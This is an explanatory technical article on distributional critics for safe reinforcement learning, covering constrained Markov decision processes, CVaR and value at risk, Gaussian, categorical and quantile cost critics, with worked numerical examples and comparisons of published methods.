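# Nonparametric distributional critics for risk-sensitive safe reinforcement learning

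## Returns, costs and the risk in their tails

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for behaviour the designer wants to limit, such as a robot driving through a hazard. The agent is trained to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a budget. Most methods compare the budget with the average cost of an episode, which is one complete run of the task, so an agent can stay within budget even if a small share of its episodes have very high costs. Nonparametric distributional critics are learned models that predict the whole probability distribution of future cost, without assuming a particular shape,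 so that training can take account of these rare high costs.

### The constrained decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′|s, a) for the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) presents the model as a simplification, since it assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment.

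A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. Many current methods train both an actor, which is the learned policy, and a critic, which predicts future reward or cost from a state and an action. Training shifts the actor towards actions with better predictions. This matters for safety because the actor learns about individual actions from the critic's predictions, long before the episode's total cost is known.

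Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the constrained Markov decision process, now the usual version of this model in safe reinforcement learning. It adds one or more cost functions c(s, a), each with a budget d. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep each expected total cost within its budget. They credit the foundations to Eitan Altman, who proved in 1999 that a finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to choose randomly between actions. Mixing low-cost and high-cost actions can use up a budget exactly, but it can also let a policy meet the budget on average with mostly low-cost episodes and a few extremely costly ones.

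*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In the navigation tasks, a step adds 1 to the cost for each kind of violation that occurs. In the locomotion tasks, a step adds 1 to the cost when the robot exceeds a speed limit. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25.

To train under the constraint, many methods have the actor maximize expected reward minus λ times expected cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The usual rule raises λ while the estimated average cost exceeds the budget d and lowers it when the estimate is below d. Tetteh and Fleming observe that this rule depends only on the gap between average cost and budget, so two policies with equal averages receive the same correction even if one spreads its cost evenly across episodes and the other concentrates it in a few. Kushwaha and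 colleagues also describe constraints that must hold at every step, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, which designers often enforce with an external filter. A limit on the tail of episode cost is stricter than a limit on the average and looser than a constraint that must hold at every step.

### The cost return and its Bellman equation

The cost return Z(s, a) is the sum of discounted costs from taking action a in state s and then following the policy π. It is a random variable because the same state and action can lead to different totals. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) explain that, in the analogous case of reward, this randomness can come from the transitions, the rewards and the policy's own actions. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean of Z, while a distributional critic predicts its distribution.

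The mean obeys the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most of reinforcement learning: expected cost from here equals expected cost at this step plus γ times expected cost from the next state and action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the expectations. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) writes the result for costs:

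Z(s, a) has the same distribution as c(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′),

where s′ comes from the transition rule and a′ from the policy. Equality in distribution is a weaker claim than equality. The two sides need not agree on any particular run, only assign the same probabilities to the same totals.

Suppose a robot's present step costs 5 and γ is 0.9. With probability 0.8 the robot next enters an empty corridor, where its cost return is certainly 0. With probability 0.2 it enters a crowded room, where its cost return is 50 or 100 with equal chance. Discounting these values gives 0, 45 and 90, and adding the present cost gives 5, 50 and 95, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The distributional update keeps these three outcomes separate, whereas their mean is 18.5, which no run produces. Bellemare and colleagues observed the same separation in the game *Space Invaders*, where their critic assigned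 separate probabilities to losing soon and to surviving instead of averaging the two.

For continuous costs, the same equation holds between probability densities. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010) derived it in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* from the fact that if the total from the current step is z and that step contributes c, the total from the next step must be (z − c)/γ. The density at z is therefore the density of the next return at (z − c)/γ, averaged over costs, next states and next actions, and divided by γ. Dividing by γ keeps the area under the curve at 1 after discounting narrows it.

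A critic learns from the equation by bootstrapping. After each observed transition, training moves the prediction at (s, a) towards the observed cost plus the discounted prediction at the next state. Because this target includes the critic's own prediction, which is wrong at the start of training, it is not obvious that the process converges to correct predictions.

### When repeated updates converge

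The convergence result needs a distance between distributions. Write F⁻¹(u) for the u-quantile, the smallest cost level that at least a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed. The p-Wasserstein distance compares two distributions F and G quantile by quantile:

W_p(F, G) = ( ∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^p du )^(1/p), with u running from 0 to 1.

For p = 1, this is the average gap between matching quantiles. The distance between two critics is the largest such value over all states and actions.

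Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, one application of the distributional Bellman update multiplies this distance by at most γ, which makes the update a γ-contraction. As in the corridor example, discounting multiplies every gap by γ, adding the same cost to both predictions leaves the gaps unchanged, and mixing over next states cannot produce a gap larger than the largest one already present. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated exact updates therefore converge to a single distribution, that of the true return. Convergence can be slow. At γ = 0.99, the error bound takes 69 updates to halve.

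The fixed-point argument requires bounded moments. The p-th moment of a variable is the expectation of its p-th power, so a finite second moment means a finite variance. Bellemare and colleagues assume that all moments are bounded. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning on Path-dependent Options* (2025), which applies the theory to option pricing, assumes only that the p-th moment of the rewards is bounded, which is enough to keep every update inside the space of distributions where the fixed-point theorem works. Costs of 0 or 1 per step meet this condition for every p because their discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. An unbounded cost with a heavy tail may have a finite mean and an infinite variance, in which case the argument holds for p = 1 but fails for p = 2.

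The choice of distance also matters. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that under two other common distances, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, the update does not push distributions apart but may not bring them closer. If one critic predicts a cost of exactly 0 and another predicts exactly 10, discounting at 0.9 changes the predictions to 0 and 9. The Wasserstein distance falls from 10 to 9, but total variation stays at its maximum because the two distributions still do not overlap.

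The guarantee does not carry over to control, where the policy changes along with the predictions. Bellemare and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, using rewards and no discounting. The first state always leads to the second, where one action yields 0 and the other yields ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal probability. The second action is therefore better by ε on average. If the critic is correct everywhere except that it predicts −ε ± 1 for that action, its Wasserstein error is 2ε. The greedy policy then chooses the action that yields 0, and after one update the critic predicts a certain return of 0 for the first state, where the true return is ε ± 1. With ε = 0.01, that update increases the error fiftyfold, from 0.02 to 1, although the predicted mean for the first state is off by only 0.01.

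In control, the mean return still converges to the optimal value at the usual rate. The whole distribution may not converge, but *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recalls that it does if the optimal policy is unique. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) have since studied which objectives distributional dynamic programming can optimize. Training a critic alongside a learning actor is closer to control than to evaluation, because the contraction applies only while the policy is fixed, and each policy change moves the distribution that the critic should reach.

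### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two numbers commonly summarize the bad end of a cost distribution. Both depend on a tail mass α, the fraction of worst outcomes under consideration. The value at risk, VaR, is the smallest cost level that outcomes exceed with probability at most α. The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average cost over the worst α fraction:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

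Finance papers such as *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario based value at risk* use α for what is 1 − α here, so their α = 0.9 is our α = 0.1. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) uses rewards, so it averages the lowest quantiles.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the difference between CVaR and the mean with 100 episodes, of which 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean is 10, within a budget of 25. The worst tenth consists of the ten costly episodes, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. They call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at 0.1, over complete episodes, is at or below the budget, so this policy is not tail-safe. If episodes can only have a cost of 0 or 100, the average constraint allows at most one costly episode in four, while tail safety allows at most one in forty.

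VaR does poorly on the same numbers. Outcomes exceed 0 with probability exactly 0.1, so VaR at 0.1 is 0, but one more costly episode in the hundred would raise it to 100. The VaR of two combined risks can also exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. For example, if two independent hazards each cost 100 with probability 0.06, each has a VaR of 0 at tail mass 0.1. At least one of them occurs with probability 0.116, so their sum has a VaR of 100. CVaR never exceeds the sum in this way. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, which extends the definition of CVaR to discrete losses, notes that it is a coherent risk measure.

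That extension matters here because episode costs are often whole numbers with many ties. For a continuous distribution, CVaR equals the average of the costs at or above VaR. In the 90/10 example, that shortcut would average all 100 episodes and give 10, whereas the quantile formula gives 100.

There is a second formula for CVaR, due to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, which turns it into a minimization:

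CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(C − η, 0)] }.

Here η is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average excess above it. In the example, any η between 0 and 100 gives η + 10 × 0.1 × (100 − η) = 100, and any η outside that range gives more. The lowest minimizing threshold, 0, is the VaR. The formula is useful in optimization because it needs only averages over sampled costs and a search over one extra number, without sorting outcomes.

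When costs cannot be negative, CVaR at 0.1 is at most ten times the mean, so an average within a budget of 25 guarantees only that the worst tenth of episodes averages no more than 250. Convergence theory gives a similarly weak guarantee for the tail. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning on Path-dependent Options* takes contraction in the 1-Wasserstein distance to mean that the tails, too, evolve in a controlled way "in theory". But that distance averages errors over all quantiles, and CVaR at 0.1 depends on only a tenth of them, so the error in CVaR can be ten times the distance. If a critic is within 2 cost units of the true distribution by this measure, its CVaR may still be wrong by 20, which is most of a budget of 25.

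The tail that a critic predicts also differs from the tail of an episode's total cost. Tetteh and Fleming stress that a critic estimates discounted cost from a given state and action, while their evaluation adds up undiscounted cost over whole episodes. At γ = 0.99, 25 consecutive violations add about 22 to the first step's cost return if they begin at the start of the episode and about 0.15 if they begin at step 500, but they use up the whole budget in both cases. The CVaR of an episode's total cost is also a static risk measure, applied once to the whole sum. It generally differs from a nested risk measure, which is applied again at every step.

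### Two senses of "nonparametric"

A critic is nonparametric in the loose sense if it does not restrict the distribution to a fixed family of shapes, such as the Gaussian, and in the strict sense if the model's size can grow with the data. The literature mixes the two senses. Bellemare and colleagues' critic is nonparametric in the loose sense because it assigns probabilities to 51 evenly spaced return values and can represent several separate peaks. They call it parametric, since a network outputs a fixed set of numbers.

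Kastner and colleagues explain why almost every practical critic is parametric. A distribution has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so a computer has to work within a "parametric family", and a Bellman update usually produces a distribution outside that family. For instance, if a critic uses 51 evenly spaced values, the update shrinks and shifts them to points between the original positions. A projection step must then map the result back into the family. The same applies to critics with a fixed number of quantiles or mixture components, and to the normalizing flows in *Flow Models for Unbounded and Geometry-Aware Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which are networks that transform a simple distribution into a complicated one and need no fixed upper or lower limit on the return.

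A critic is nonparametric in the strict sense if its representation grows with the data. It could store every observed episode cost, use a smoothed density with one bump per observation, or use a mixture or particle set that adds members as data arrive. Morimura and colleagues contrasted their Gaussian and Laplace models with their own particle method, which they called nonparametric and described in another 2010 paper, but a particle set of constant size would be nonparametric only in a loose sense. The distinction matters in the tail. A critic with 32 quantiles can represent many distribution shapes, but only three or four of those quantiles describe the worst 10%, and more data will not increase that number.

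### Random outcomes and scarce data

A predicted distribution, however flexible, covers only one kind of uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues emphasize that the return distribution describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. That randomness would remain even with unlimited data, while uncertainty about the environment comes from having too few observations and shrinks as they accumulate.

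Confusing them is dangerous exactly where safety matters. Suppose the 90/10 policy has passed through some state in only three episodes. The probability that all three incur zero cost is 0.73. A distributional critic fitted to three such episodes may predict a narrow spike at 0, which looks like strong evidence of safety but results from a small, lucky sample.

A common remedy is to train several critics and measure how far they disagree. Tetteh and Fleming do this in one of their controllers. They compute a CVaR from the quantiles each cost critic predicts, and use the standard deviation of these CVaRs across critics as a proxy for the lack of data. When collecting experience, the controller subtracts a multiple of this standard deviation from the predicted tail cost, which draws exploration towards actions on which the critics disagree, but the actor's objective uses the average CVaR. Disagreement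 is an imperfect measure, because critics trained on the same few lucky episodes can all make the same error.

Scarce data also limit evaluation. Tetteh and Fleming estimate the tail as the mean cost of the ten highest-cost episodes in a test of 100. If each episode has a 10% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs 0, the true CVaR is 100. But the number of costly episodes in a test has a standard deviation of 3, and a test with only seven gives an estimate of 70. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes will be missing from about nine in ten such tests.

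## Gaussian cost critics and the errors of their shape assumption

The simplest distributional cost critic predicts the mean and variance of the cost return for each state and action, and treats the distribution as a Gaussian, the symmetric bell curve that those two numbers fully determine. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) introduced a method of this kind, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (*WCSAC*), which later papers still use as a baseline. It extends Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and gives the actor a bonus for keeping its choices random. An earlier safe version of Soft Actor-Critic compared the predicted mean cost with the budget, whereas WCSAC uses the predicted CVaR and raises the Lagrange multiplier while that CVaR exceeds the budget.

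### Learning the mean and the variance

Write Q for the mean of the cost return and V for its variance. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

For the variance, Yang and colleagues use a longer recursion from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), the paper from which they take the Gaussian critic. Substituting the equation for the mean cancels most of its terms and leaves

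V(s, a) = γ² ( E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)] ).

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the average variance within each next state and action, and the second is the variance of their means. The present cost drops out because adding a constant to every outcome does not change the variance.

In the earlier corridor example, the empty corridor has mean 0 and variance 0, and the crowded room has mean 75 and variance 625. With probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the first term is 125 and the second is 900. Multiplying their sum by 0.81 gives a variance of 830, or a standard deviation of 28.8. Calculating directly from the three outcomes 5, 50 and 95 gives the same result. The recursion is exact for any distribution with a finite variance. The Gaussian assumption introduces error later, when the critic uses the mean and variance to estimate the tail.

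The training loss is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted Gaussian and the target Gaussian. In one dimension, as Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, it reduces to

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. Training therefore amounts to two ordinary regression problems, and Yang and colleagues give each its own network.

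The variance recursion in the second regression needs an average over next states, but a stored transition contains only one. With a single transition, the target becomes (c + γQ′)² − Q² + γ²V′, where Q′ and V′ are the predictions at the next state. This is −317 if the robot entered the corridor and 5,420 if it entered the room. The weighted average is 830, the correct variance, but the loss compares standard deviations, and a negative target does not have one. If a program replaces the negative target with 0, the prediction that minimizes the loss is the average of the target standard deviations, 0.2 × 73.6 = 14.7, which is about half the true value. A critic trained this way can therefore understate the risk even before the Gaussian assumption introduces any error.

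### From two numbers to a tail

For a Gaussian, CVaR has a closed form:

CVaR_α = Q + √V × φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α.

φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to the left of x, so z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the point with area α to its right. The integral of xφ(x) from z to infinity is φ(z), and dividing it by α gives the average of the worst α fraction. This average is the multiplier on the standard deviation, which is 1.755 at α = 0.1 and 0.798 at α = 0.5.

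A policy with 90 episodes of cost 0 and 10 of cost 100 has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 62.7, but the true value is 100. With a budget of 80, an actor using the formula would treat the policy as safe. At α = 0.5, the formula overestimates CVaR, giving 33.9 instead of the true value of 20. With a budget of 25, the actor would give up reward to fix a policy that already met the constraint.

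| Tail mass α | Gaussian estimate | True CVaR | Largest CVaR for this mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.0 | 100 | 958.2 |
| 0.01 | 90.0 | 100 | 308.5 |
| 0.1 | 62.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 52.0 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 20 |

The Gaussian estimate is too low for α between about 0.0035 and 0.19 and too high outside that range. This is partly because the fitted Gaussian puts 37% of its probability on negative costs, which cannot occur, and balances them with too much probability on moderately high costs. At α = 0.5, the formula gives a CVaR of 33.9, but non-negative costs with a mean of 10 cannot have a CVaR above 20.

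Yang and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, an earlier benchmark of simulated robots. A robot drove past a hazard to reach a goal. Each step inside the hazard cost 1, and the budget was 15. They trained every method with three random seeds and ran 300 test episodes. The method that constrained only the mean had an average cost of 14.3 and a CVaR of 141.8 at α = 0.1. WCSAC trained at α = 0.1 reduced the average cost to 1.4 and the CVaR to 14.3, just within the budget, but the average return fell from 0.27 to −0.43.

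In both results the CVaR is about ten times the mean, which is possible only if nearly all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes. The episode costs are therefore distributed roughly as in the 90/10 example, where the Gaussian is badly wrong, yet WCSAC still met its budget. When Yang and colleagues trained it at larger tail masses, its average cost rose to 1.8 at α = 0.5 and 4.2 at α = 0.9, but its CVaR was much further below the limit of 15, at 3.6 and 4.6 respectively. Overestimates at large α, like those in the table, would widen the margin in this way. But WCSAC also applies its limit at every step of the episode, which could widen the margin for other reasons, and three seeds are too few to separate the causes.

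Tetteh and Fleming reimplemented the Gaussian critic for four locomotion tasks, with a budget of 25 and a fixed Lagrange multiplier of 5. It was tail-safe on all three seeds for HalfCheetah and Ant, but not for Hopper and Walker2d. OQ-SAC, their own method with quantile critics, was also tail-safe on every seed for Hopper and on four of five for Walker2d, where the remaining seed had a CVaR of 28.3. This favours the more flexible critic, but it is a limited test of the formula's accuracy because, with a fixed multiplier, the predicted CVaR was never compared with the budget during training. An error mattered only if it changed which actions looked better.

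### The worst case for a given mean and variance

The mean and variance do put a limit on CVaR. Split the outcomes into the worst α fraction, with average m, and the rest. Since the overall mean is μ, the rest must average μ − α(m − μ)/(1 − α). The variance between the two groups is then

(m − μ)² × α/(1 − α),

and it cannot exceed the total variance σ². Rearranging gives

CVaR_α ≤ μ + σ √((1 − α)/α).

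Equality holds when the cost does not vary within either group, so the worst distribution has only two values. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) gives these values, which in the notation used here are μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) with probability α and μ − σ√(α/(1 − α)) otherwise. For μ = 10, σ = 30 and α = 0.1, the cost is 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, so the running example is the worst case for its mean and variance.

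The bound is well known in finance and robust optimization. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives it differently, from the largest possible average excess over a threshold, and credits Zymler and colleagues with discovering that VaR and CVaR have the same worst case. VaR can approach that value but not reach it, because in the running example it stays at 0 until more than a tenth of episodes are costly.

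*Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (2016) notes that the bound closely resembles a weighted sum of mean and standard deviation, so it can directly replace the Gaussian formula. At α = 0.1, the multiplier on the standard deviation would be 3 instead of 1.755. If the critic's mean and variance were right, the estimate would never be too low, whatever the shape of the cost distribution. But the bound reduces reward because it allows less variation in cost. With a mean cost of 10 and a budget of 25, the Gaussian formula allows a standard deviation of 8.5 and the bound allows only 5. At α = 0.01 the multipliers are 2.67 and 9.95, so the bound soon becomes too strict to be of much use as α falls.

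The two multipliers differ because distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different tails. Suppose a second policy's episodes cost about 7 with probability 0.99 and about 308 with probability 0.01. Its mean is also 10 and its standard deviation 30, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is only 37. A Gaussian critic would estimate 62.7 for both policies. The 90/10 policy is much worse at α = 0.1, but the second policy is worse at α = 0.01, with a CVaR of 308 against 100. No formula based only on the mean and variance can rank them correctly at either level, because it gives them the same score.

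Extra information about the tail narrows the range of risk values possible for a given mean and variance. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) gives an example with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 10, using a risk measure that gives more weight to higher quantiles. The worst-case distribution under this measure has a CVaR at 0.1 of about 22.1. If outside information rules out that value, the worst-case risk falls.

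### Why researchers keep the Gaussian

The main argument for the Gaussian is that it saves computation. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* trains one policy for many risk levels, drawing a new α for each episode, and needs a CVaR for every stored transition at every update. The closed form provides it with almost no extra computation. *TRC* (2023), which uses the formula in a trust-region method, assumes a Gaussian because estimating CVaR by sampling takes a lot of computation. This argument is weaker when the critic already outputs quantiles, since averaging the highest few also takes little computation. Yet *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) trains a quantile critic and then reduces it to a mean and a mean square for its constraint. The 90/10 policy and the policy with rare costs of 308 both have a mean of 10 and a mean square of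 1,000.

The formula also gives the actor a simple training signal that is smooth in both the mean and the standard deviation. Every observed cost helps to estimate these two numbers, whereas only a few quantiles describe the worst tenth. *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Sjölund, 2023) uses networks whose predicted mean and standard deviation are both convex in the action, which means they curve upwards and have no false minima. A sum of convex functions is convex, so gradient descent can find the best action without a separate actor. The paper's printed multiplier, φ(α)/Φ(α), is worth checking against the formula above before reusing the method, because it is 0.74 at α = 0.1 and would put the running example's CVaR at 32. Zhang and Sjölund suggest a more general distribution as future work.

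*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* also defends the Gaussian shape with two arguments. The first is that its driving tasks limit the loss from a collision, so the Gaussian's thin tail should do little harm. The second is that the Gaussian applies only to one state and action at a time, so the distribution for a whole state can still have several peaks. Neither argument is fully convincing. The running example is bounded at 100, and the Gaussian still misses by 37. The corridor example fixes both the state and the action but still has three separate outcomes, because the next state is random.

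Two recent methods keep the Gaussian while partly acknowledging these limits. Günster and colleagues use it to predict future constraint violations for simulated robots. A model of the robot's dynamics then converts the actor's choice into an action that should keep the CVaR below a threshold. They present the Gaussian as an illustration and also test a quantile network. Their method lowers the threshold when observed costs exceed the budget and raises it when costs are under budget. This can compensate for a constant error in the CVaR estimate, but not for errors that vary by state, because all states share one threshold. In a navigation task, the method was safer and performed better than its competitors, including WCSAC. Günster and colleagues credit much of this to the dynamics model, so the result provides little evidence about the Gaussian.

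Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastDSAC*, offer better evidence for a Gaussian critic, but they use it to estimate reward rather than cost when training simulated humanoid robots. Replacing it with a critic that used fixed return values, while keeping the same actor design, lowered returns on all nine tasks they compared, by about half on one balancing task. The Gaussian needs no preset range of returns, and its updates to the mean shrink where the predicted variance is large, which they think reduces overestimation. But their actor uses only the predicted mean, so errors in the tail can hardly hurt it. The results are therefore not evidence that a Gaussian critic is accurate enough for a safety constraint on CVaR.

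Yang and colleagues identified their Gaussian approximation as one to revisit, and they added a quantile version in their 2022 journal paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*.

### Penalizing variance without a distribution

An algorithm can also penalize the variance of returns directly, without predicting their distribution. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, maximizing the expected return minus β times its variance, where β sets the aversion to risk. Earlier methods trained a second critic to predict the variance. Panda and colleagues replace that critic with one of two running statistics. The first, random scaling, measures how much the learned value estimates have fluctuated around their own running average. The second, an online bootstrap, keeps ten copies of the value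 table, updates each on a random half of the transitions, and takes the variance of their predictions. "Nonparametric" in the title describes how they estimate the variance.

Neither statistic measures the variance of returns directly. As Panda and colleagues acknowledge, disagreement among the copies mostly reflects scarce data rather than the randomness of outcomes. Their convergence proof requires only that the estimate be bounded, even if it is inaccurate. The proof treats the penalty as fixed, so the penalty cancels in the difference between two sets of value estimates, and the update remains a γ-contraction. The same argument would work for any bounded penalty, including one unrelated to risk, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

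In a grid world with a region of random rewards, random scaling cut the variance of returns from about 3,000 to about 500 with little change in the mean. Panda and colleagues also tested it in a simulation of superconducting wire production built from real sensor data, with 400 test episodes for each value of β. At β = 0.01, the standard deviation of returns fell from 6.78 to 2.52, and the average of the worst tenth rose from 50.8 to 52.6. These returns are rewards, so higher is better.

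The other settings show that variance and tail are only loosely connected. At β = 0.001 the standard deviation was a quarter lower than with no penalty, but the worst tenth had the same average, 50.8, because the mean also fell. The highest average for the worst tenth, 53.4, came at β = 1, where the standard deviation was 4.16, well above the minimum. The Gaussian formula, adapted to rewards, would have given that policy an estimate of 50.7 and ranked it third of the five. Across the five policies, the average of the worst tenth was between 1.1 and 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, whereas a Gaussian critic assumes 1.755 for all of them.

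## Critics built from fixed bins or quantiles

A critic can store a cost distribution as a histogram, with fixed cost levels and a learned probability for each, or as a list of quantiles, with fixed probabilities and learned cost levels. Both can represent the two peaks of the running example, which has 90 episodes of cost 0 and 10 of cost 100, but they make different errors in the tail.

### The categorical critic

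Bellemare and colleagues introduced the histogram version, C51, in 2017. It is named after its 51 fixed values, or atoms, which are evenly spaced between a chosen minimum and maximum. For each state and action, a neural network outputs one score per atom, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

To build a training target from an observed transition, the algorithm first moves each atom z_j to c + γz_j, where it keeps the probability that the critic assigns to z_j at the next state and action. Any value beyond the end of the grid then moves back to the end. Most of the remaining values fall between grid points, so the algorithm splits each one's probability between its two neighbours and gives more to the nearer one. *XQCfD* (2026), a recent actor-critic method that still uses this critic, writes the target probability of atom i in a form equivalent to

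m_i = Σ_j p_j(s′, a′) × max(0, 1 − |clip(c + γz_j) − z_i| / Δz),

where Δz is the spacing and "clip" moves values back inside the grid.

In the corridor example, the three possible costs are 5, 50 and 95, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. On a grid of 0, 10, 20, ..., 100, the value 50 stays where it is, 5 is split into probabilities of 0.4 at 0 and 0.4 at 10, and 95 is split into 0.05 at 90 and 0.05 at 100. The mean stays at 18.5, but the variance rises from 830 to 853. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a trade-off in which C51 preserves the mean and overestimates the variance. For a safety constraint, the error is on the cautious side, because spreading a distribution without moving its mean can raise CVaR but cannot lower it. In this example, CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from 95 to 100.

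The spreading accumulates over updates. Each projection adds at most Δz²/4 to the variance, and discounting multiplies earlier additions by γ² per step, so the total is at most Δz²/(4(1 − γ²)). With 51 atoms from 0 to 100 and γ = 0.99, a critic could predict a standard deviation as high as 7.1 for a cost return that is certain. Bellemare and colleagues saw a similar effect in Atari games, which are deterministic. Their predicted distributions were often close to Gaussian, which they attributed to the discretization.

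The training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ m_i log p_i, the standard loss for classifiers. Over many transitions, the prediction that minimizes it is the average of their targets. If 80% of transitions lead to the corridor and 20% to the crowded room, the critic learns the correct mixture from one next state at a time. The Gaussian critic's variance target does not have this property. However, cross-entropy ignores the distance between atoms. If the target puts all its probability on 100 and the critic puts only half there, the loss is the same whether the other half is on 90 or on 0.

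Bellemare and colleagues had no proof that the projected update converges. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) supplied much of the missing theory by showing that, for a fixed policy, the projected update is a contraction in the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities.

### Where the grid ends

Clipping is a more serious problem for safety than spreading. If the grid for the running example ends at 50, the critic moves every cost of 100 to 50. Its mean is 5 instead of 10, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50 instead of 100. This underestimate is larger than the Gaussian formula's, which gives 62.7, and more data cannot correct it.

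A wide grid avoids clipping but has lower resolution. If undiscounted episode costs can reach 1,000, then 51 atoms are 20 apart, which is most of a budget of 25. Discounted costs of 0 or 1 per step are easier to handle because their total cannot exceed 100 at γ = 0.99. Bellemare and colleagues set their grid from −10 to 10 after trials on five games and treated all returns beyond it as equivalent. That worked well for maximizing scores, but a safety critic must distinguish between high costs, and such a grid merges those beyond its range.

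Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, train the endpoints of the grid together with the critic. Their critic predicts a single expected value rather than the return distribution. Training encodes this value as a narrow Gaussian over 128 bins because a classification loss can give smoother gradients than squared error. A penalty on the grid's width keeps the bins narrow, and a constraint, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier, limits how much of the Gaussian may fall outside the grid.

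The width penalty and the constraint were both necessary. Without the penalty, the grid grew without limit, because the critic can classify every target perfectly once they all fall in one very wide bin. The constraint was needed because the grid could otherwise become too narrow on tasks whose returns grew during training, such as making a cheetah run.

On 11 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each, the learned grid generally performed as well as a fixed grid from −100 to 100, and clearly better on some humanoid tasks. Chang and colleagues also used the final learned grids as fixed grids from the start of training. This helped on some tasks but was less suitable where the best range kept growing.

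None of these tasks had a safety cost, and the method would need changes to handle one. Its constraint limits the probability outside the grid, regardless of how far outside it lies. The earlier policy's episodes cost about 7 with probability 0.99 and about 308 with probability 0.01. If the same constraint applied to this full distribution and allowed 1% outside, the grid could end at 7, and CVaR at α = 0.1 would fall from 37 to 7. The learned grids were also almost symmetric around zero, which would waste about half the bins on negative costs.

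### Learning quantiles with the pinball loss

Dabney and colleagues removed the grid in their 2017 paper on quantile regression. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, outputs N values, each representing a slice of the distribution with probability 1/N. The quantile at a slice's midpoint is the best single value for it in 1-Wasserstein distance, so QR-DQN estimates the quantiles at levels (2i − 1)/(2N) for i from 1 to N. The values can adjust to whatever range the costs cover.

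The critic learns each quantile with the pinball loss. If u is the target minus the prediction, the loss at level τ is

ρ_τ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

At τ = 0.9, an underestimate therefore adds nine times as much to the loss as an overestimate of the same size. To find the minimizer, suppose the prediction θ rises slightly. The loss falls at rate τ for targets above θ and rises at rate 1 − τ for targets below it. If F(θ) is the fraction of targets below θ, the slope of the average loss is

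(1 − τ)F(θ) − τ(1 − F(θ)) = F(θ) − τ.

The slope is zero when a fraction τ of the targets lies below θ, so θ is then the τ-quantile. The 2017 paper's formula is correct, but its prose swaps the two weights. A programmer who followed that description would train the 0.1-quantile instead of the 0.9-quantile. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) gives the weights correctly.

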